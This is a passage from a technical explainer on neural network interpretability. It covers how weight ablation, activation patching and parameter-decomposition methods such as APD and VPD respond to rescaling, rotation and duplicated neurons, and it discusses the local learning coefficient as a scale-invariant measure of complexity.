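This is a good reason not to treat the result at 320 steps as a refutation, but it doesn't establish that the current decomposition is robust enough. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness combining explanations requires, and they suspect that VPD could be made substantially more robust. They suggest that a future adversary could concentrate on the subcomponents that other inputs need. That would be a more relevant test than an unrestricted search, because combining explanations means switching on exactly these subcomponents.

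The requirement may also make decompositions harder to learn. When Cao and colleagues added a random-ablation version of it to the training loss of a GPT-2 transcoder, success on their odd-one-out test fell from 54% to 18%, about the level of guessing. Removing the ablation loss from a modified form of VPD lowered its score from 43% to 28% on GPT-2 but raised it on two larger models. Removing it also made the components less suitable for editing. Cao and colleagues left the loss out of their own method but still think it could be valuable, because it encourages components that researchers can edit in any combination. The odd-one-out test does not measure whether explanations combine, so a higher score without the loss is not evidence against the requirement.

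### The choice of prompts in activation patching

Activation patching depends on its inputs at least as much as weight ablation does, because it uses two prompts and changing either one can change the result. Researchers often run patching on prompts written for a single task and average the effects, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Narrow prompts can be an advantage, though. With a prompt for which the model needs weight A from the earlier example, and a suitable second prompt, patching the neuron that A feeds into could reveal a large effect that an average over general text would hide. But a researcher with that prompt could also remove A and see the rise of 3 nats. Averaging over a large body of text would hide rare effects when a neuron's activation is set to zero, just as it does when a weight is removed. The problem comes from the choice of inputs and the averaging, whether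 the researcher changes weights or activations.

Weight ablation makes it easier to test a finding on different inputs because it needs no second prompt. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, targeted decomposition has a further advantage over patching because the researcher supplies only a set of inputs and doesn't have to choose a metric or specify the task.

The second prompt is still useful, because comparing the two prompts leaves out most of the processing they share. Targeted decomposition instead returns everything the model needs to process the chosen inputs. For the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-layer model, this included subcomponents that are active at the start of every line.

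## Does the answer change when the same function is written with different weights?

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and training ends at only one of them. Even with the inputs fixed, a weight's measured importance can depend on which one. A change to the weights that leaves the output the same on every input is called a reparameterisation symmetry. If a method gives a different answer after such a change, part of its answer describes the particular set of weights rather than the function they compute.

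Two networks with the same outputs can use different algorithms, so a weight-level method need not give the same answer for both. One network might add numbers digit by digit while another looks up the answer in a table, and a good account of their mechanisms would differ. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* sets a narrower standard, that a decomposition should ignore changes to the weights that leave the underlying algorithm the same. The clearest examples are changes to a network's labels, units or axes.

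### Labels, units and axes

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only their order and therefore their labels.

Rescaling the weights can change the size of a neuron's activation without changing the function the network computes. In the one-neuron network h = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2), y = h, we can multiply both input weights by 10 and the output weight by 0.1. The neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, but the output stays the same because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). This rescaling works for any positive factor, but not for GELU, the smoother function in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Attention heads can be rescaled whatever activation function the neurons use, because their weights affect the output only through the query-key and value-output products.

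A change of basis alters the axes. When a network multiplies by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, with nothing nonlinear in between, we can insert any invertible matrix G and its inverse:

(B·G)(G⁻¹·A) = B·A

If one matrix applies a change of basis and the next reverses it, the numbers between them change but the result stays the same. A head's value and output matrices allow any such change. A ReLU layer does not, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Query and key matrices are an intermediate case. Kim (2026) explains in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that many models encode word positions by rotating the queries and keys, which restricts the possible changes of basis but still allows rescaling.

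### A rescaled attention head

If an attention head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, its attention score depends on these weights only through their product, 6. Multiplying the query weight by 10 and dividing the key weight by 10 gives 20 and 0.3, but the product is still 6. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in the product, the gradient for each weight equals the other weight.

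| Measure | Query weight | Key weight | Query weight, rescaled | Key weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Weight times gradient | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Product after zeroing the weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by size, the key weight matters more before the rescaling and the query weight matters more afterwards. Judging by gradient gives the opposite order in both cases. Weight times gradient stays at 6 because the factors of 10 cancel, and zeroing either weight reduces the product to 0 in both heads. The effect of adding a fixed amount does depend on the scaling. Adding 0.1 to the query weight raises the product to 6.3 in the original head but only to 6.03 in the rescaled one.

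### A rotated matrix

Zeroing is less reliable after a change of basis. Let A and B both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that together they return their input unchanged. Rotating the two hidden coordinates by 45 degrees gives

A′ = 0.71·(1, 1; −1, 1) and B′ = 0.71·(1, −1; 1, 1)

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The product B′·A′ is still the identity. The outputs differ once a researcher sets the first hidden coordinate to zero:

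| Input | Nothing removed | First coordinate removed, original | First coordinate removed, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

In the original network, the first coordinate carries only the first input, whereas in the rotated network each coordinate carries half of each input. The weight-times-gradient scores also change. If the loss depends only on how strongly the first input reaches the first output, the two coordinates score 1 and 0 before the rotation and 0.5 each after it.

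Other changes of basis can make the discrepancy as large as we like. With B = (1, 100; 0, 1) and A = (1, −100; 0, 1), the product is again the identity, but removing the first hidden coordinate changes the output for the input (0,1) from (0,1) to (100,1). Kim proves that the deleted piece can be any size at or above the strength of the product's weakest direction, even though the function before the deletion stays the same.

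### Kim's audit of gradient rankings

Researchers often rank parts of a network by the size of their gradients and prune the ones at the bottom. Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking at all without changing the function. The proof needs only two conditions, that each part can change scale independently and that none of the gradients involved is zero. In the example, the combined gradient of the query and key weights, after multiplying the query weight by c and dividing the key weight by c, is

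√(9/c² + 4c²)

This score is 3.6 in the original head, where c = 1, and 20 in the rescaled head, where c = 10. It can't go below about 3.5 but has no upper limit, so a researcher could put a layer's heads in any order by raising their scores one at a time. Kim reversed the ranking of 12 heads in a trained DistilBERT model this way, using scales between 0.16 and 4.5, and none of the model's predictions changed.

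Kim then tested how much rescaling matters when it is less deliberate. In each test, Kim compared a trained model with a rescaled copy after checking that their predictions matched. In 66 tests on single attention layers of language classifiers, the two versions typically shared only one of their three highest-ranked heads (a median overlap of 1/3).

The differences sometimes had large effects on pruning. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The sets chosen using the original and rescaled weights differed by only four heads. The model pruned according to the original weights scored 50.92%, about chance, while the one pruned according to the rescaled weights scored 94.84%. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and it shows that the original weights from training don't necessarily give the better ranking.

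Kim chose the scales in these tests, and paired matrices in ordinary models seem to be closer in size. Equalising them in eight public models required scales of only 0.84 to 1.08. Mild rescaling made less difference on average, with an overlap of 0.79 between the top three heads in repeated tests on DistilBERT. But it still produced a gap of 18 percentage points between two pruned versions of a paraphrase-detection model. Some compression methods also deliberately rescale or rotate the weights, so a downloaded model may no longer have the scales it had after training.

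### Remedies

Kim tested several ways to remove the dependence on scale. The most direct is to remove a whole head's output and measure how much the model's outputs change. With this method, the top three heads were the same in the original and rescaled models in all 66 tests. It takes a separate run for each head, and the result still depends on the inputs, as with any ablation.

Balancing rescales the two matrices in each pair to the same size before measurement. The pairs (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both become (2.45, 2.45), so their gradients also agree. A path-normalised score multiplies the size of a block of weights by the size of its gradient, which cancels the scale without altering the model. Both methods gave perfect agreement in the 66 tests and need no runs beyond the usual gradient calculation. But neither deals with rotations, which change what each coordinate does while leaving the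 matrix the same size.

A fourth score is unaffected by any change of basis. It measures how steeply the loss changes with the product B·A under changes that preserve the product's rank. In the rotation example, where the loss depends only on the path from the first input to the first output, the score is 1 before and after the rotation. The score is a single number for the whole product, so it cannot rank the hidden coordinates. Kim argues that no score could do so consistently, because the coordinates are not a property of the product.

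The versions can agree on a ranking that is wrong. Balancing led to identical pruning decisions in all 14 of the larger tests, but Kim notes that a decision the versions share can still damage the model.

Another approach is to convert the metric, the rule for measuring distances between sets of weights, along with the weights. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that gradient-based measures then stay consistent. In the rescaled head, a step of 1 in the query weight would count as a step of 0.1. This requires a record of the conversion, because a researcher who downloads a model with weights of 20 and 0.3 cannot know that they were once 2 and 3. The paper leaves symmetries within a single space of weights to future work.

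### Which weight-level methods give the same answer?

We can work out how each method responds to these changes from its formula or its training losses.

| Method | Reordering | Rescaling | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a weight or its gradient | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Weight times gradient | Same | Same | Changes |
| Binary weight mask | Same | Same | Changes |
| APD | Same | Changes | Same |
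| VPD | Same | Small changes | Same |

A binary mask either keeps a weight or sets it to zero, so masking a rescaled network gives a rescaled copy of the masked network, with the same output. Training adjusts each mask entry according to how the loss responds to that entry. This response is the weight times its gradient, which rescaling also leaves unchanged. With the same random draws, the procedure in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* would therefore arrive at the same mask.

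Rotation does affect masks. Passing the first input to the first output takes one weight in each of the original identity matrices, but two in each of the rotated matrices, because half of the signal then travels through each hidden coordinate. A researcher who counted the weights in the mask would conclude that the task had become twice as complex.

Suppose a parameter decomposition splits a network's weights as θ = P1 + P2, and we rotate or rescale the network. Applying the same change to P1 and P2 gives two new parts that add up to the new weights. A network made of the new P1 alone computes the same function as one made of the old P1 alone. Every decomposition of the original network therefore has a counterpart in the rewritten one, and any loss that depends only on outputs is the same for both. Only losses that depend directly on the weights or internal activations can differ.

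APD has two losses that involve the weights. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. After the rescaling, an error of 0.1 in the query weight of 2 becomes an error of 1, so its square is 100 times as large, while the squared error for the key weight is 100 times smaller. This puts more pressure on training to match the query weight and less to match the key weight. The second loss is the simplicity penalty, a proxy for the rank of each part that sums powers of the strengths of its directions. Rescaling changes those strengths but not the true rank. Rotation changes neither loss, because it preserves both the strengths and the squared differences.

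*Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges a further weakness in APD's simplicity penalty. The penalty measures rank separately for each weight matrix, so layers are "still slightly privileged". For example, a network could compute ReLU(3x) with one neuron, or it could compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) with two neurons in different layers and add the results. Each neuron needs one rank-one piece to read its input and another to write its output, so the single neuron has a total rank of 2 and the pair has a total rank of 4. APD would treat the two-layer version as more complex, although the two are arguably the same computation. This counts against one of the main claims for weight-level methods, that they can find mechanisms wherever they are in the network.

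VPD has less trouble with rescaling. Its subcomponents stay rank-one after any invertible change of basis, its two reconstruction losses compare outputs, and its two minimality losses depend only on the causal importance values. However, its remainder penalty is a squared error on the raw weights, so it has the same problem as APD's. The causal importance network could also introduce differences, because Bushnaq and colleagues divide each activation vector by its root mean square before the network receives it. If we make one head's values ten times as large and shrink its output weights to match, that head dominates the vector entering the output matrix, and the normalisation shrinks the other heads' entries. The importance network could learn to undo a rotation exactly with its first layer, but it could undo this change only approximately.

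In the rotated identity example, VPD would do better than a mask. As with the unrotated matrix, inputs that lie along the axes favour splitting A′ into one piece that reads (1,0) and another that reads (0,1), wherever these pieces write. Removing the first piece would eliminate the response to (1,0) and leave the response to (0,1) unchanged, as in the original network. A rotation could still affect the outcome in practice, because optimisers such as Adam adjust each parameter separately and may reach a different solution when the axes change.

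Some descriptions of VPD's subcomponents also depend on scale. One is the share of a query subcomponent's weight that lies in each head. Making one head's queries ten times as large and its keys ten times as small would increase that head's share without changing what any head does. The static interaction strength between a query and a key subcomponent would stay the same, because the two factors cancel in their product. The finding that most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head would also survive, because rescaling does not change which weights are zero. The statement that one of them has most of its weight in a single head is less secure.

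Methods that compare two models need both to be in the same basis. Sun and colleagues transplant a head's query matrix from a tuned model into its base model but leave the keys behind. If someone had rewritten only the tuned model in a different basis, a query weight of 20 would be multiplied by the base model's key weight of 3, giving 60. Subtracting one model's weights from another's to detect backdoors would fail in a similar way. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models usually share a basis, unless a later compression step has changed the basis of one of them.

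### Activation methods

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because of where researchers usually apply it. Rescaling or rotating the matrices inside an attention head doesn't change the output of the whole head, so patching that output gives the same result. Patching a ReLU neuron also gives the same result after rescaling, because if the neuron's activation becomes ten times as large in both runs, its outgoing weights become a tenth as large.

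Patching a single coordinate inside a head is different, because the value and output matrices allow rotation. In the identity example, replacing the first hidden coordinate with its value on the input (0,0) gives the outputs in the earlier table, (0,0) in the original network and (0.5, −0.5) in the rotated one. The residual stream can often be rotated too. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) explains that models that normalise by the root mean square allow any rotation, provided that the adjacent weights change to match. Models that also subtract the mean allow only rotations that preserve the direction of the mean. A researcher can still patch a direction in the residual stream and get a consistent answer, as long as the direction is rotated with everything else.

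Karasan tested a measurement that depends on the choice of axes in a way that is easy to miss. It compares a model's activations on a text with a copy in which each coordinate's values have been shuffled separately, and uses the difference to estimate how many directions the model uses to represent the text. Suppose all the activations lie along (1,1). Shuffling breaks the link between the two coordinates, so the copy differs from the real data and the method counts one direction. If we rotate the axes so that the data lie along (1,0), shuffling only reorders the points and the method counts none. Karasan used the counts to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five language models, rotating the axes changed a median of 26% of these judgements, while repeating the shuffling with a new random seed changed none of 1,200.

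Rescaling can distort activation-based pruning just as it can distort gradient-based pruning. One method removes the neurons whose activations vary least. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applied it to ReLU networks before and after rescaling their neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100. Of the neurons kept in either version, only 35% were kept in both, about what random choice would give. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights made the method keep the same neurons in both versions. This score estimates the neuron's effect on the output, which rescaling doesn't change.

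Duplicate neurons are harder to deal with, for both weights and activations. The function y = 2·ReLU(x) can be written with either one neuron whose outgoing weight is 2 or two identical neurons whose outgoing weights are each 1. On an input of 1, removing the single neuron reduces the output from 2 to 0, while removing one of the copies reduces it only to 1. No choice of units or axes can reconcile these results, but VPD could if the copies are in the same layer. The two neurons have the same input weights, so a single rank-one subcomponent can supply the weights for both, and removing it reduces the output to 0. Whether the answers should agree depends on the question, because someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about the second copy.

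In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show how much such additions can alter a network's representations. They started with two-neuron networks that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and added neurons that had no net effect on the output, along with copies and changes of scale. The resulting networks computed exactly the same function, but their patterns of similarity between inputs could be almost uncorrelated. An added neuron whose outgoing weight is zero would not mislead patching or ablation, because changing its activation has no effect. This favours causal tests, on either weights or activations, over comparisons of representations.

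### Does training choose a meaningful basis?

If training always settled on one version of the weights for a function, and that version reflected what the network does, the other versions would matter less. For neurons, the nonlinear function already fixes the axes. Rotating a ReLU or GELU layer changes its output, so the question of what a single neuron does is at least well defined.

Training can also help to fix the scale. Many training procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights. If two weights multiply to 6, that sum is 13 for weights of 2 and 3, about 400 for 20 and 0.3, and 12 at the minimum, when both weights are about 2.45. The penalty therefore pushes paired weights towards equal sizes, which may be why the public models that Kim examined were close to balanced. Theiss and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, the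 weights with the smallest total size allow only one pattern of similarity between inputs, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

However, the size of the weights cannot distinguish the rotated matrices from the originals, because the squared weights in A′ and B′ add up to 4, the same as in the original identity matrices. An optimiser that treats each weight separately might favour some axes over others, but that would not give those axes any role in the computation. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate inside a head's value and output matrices to mean anything. VPD's subcomponents and the value-output product avoid this problem because neither relies on single coordinates.

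### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers have looked for a measure of complexity that is the same however the weights are written. The best developed is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define by counting the nearby weights that work almost as well as the trained ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings, close to the trained ones, whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, in the simplest case,

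V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings work, so the network needs less precision. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the weights make no difference.

The query and key weights show why λ does not depend on scale. Suppose the loss is (q·k − 6)², where q is the query weight and k the key weight. The loss is zero along the whole curve q·k = 6, and the settings with a loss below ε form a thin band around it. The band's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, even though there are two weights. At (20, 0.3) the band is about 5.5 times narrower than at (2, 3), but its width is still proportional to √ε, so rescaling changes c but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible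 change to the weights that preserves the loss, including rescaling and rotation.

Estimating λ is more difficult. Lau and colleagues take many small random steps near the trained weights, with a pull towards low loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average. Their estimates closely matched known values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. The estimates also stayed the same when they rescaled a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. But that test worked only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand, using the known scaling factor. Otherwise, the steps would have had to be impractically small. For a real model, the procedure would have to learn the right step sizes.

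The coefficient also depends on the data, because the loss does, and it describes a whole set of weights without indicating which of them produce a behaviour. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* speculates that a version for selected weights might replace APD's rank penalty and remove its bias towards single layers. But selecting weights brings back part of the original problem, because a rotation mixes the rows of a head's query matrix, even though the whole matrix remains the same group of weights. The proof of invariance also doesn't cover the case that causes problems for APD, because splitting one neuron into two in different layers is not an invertible change to the weights.
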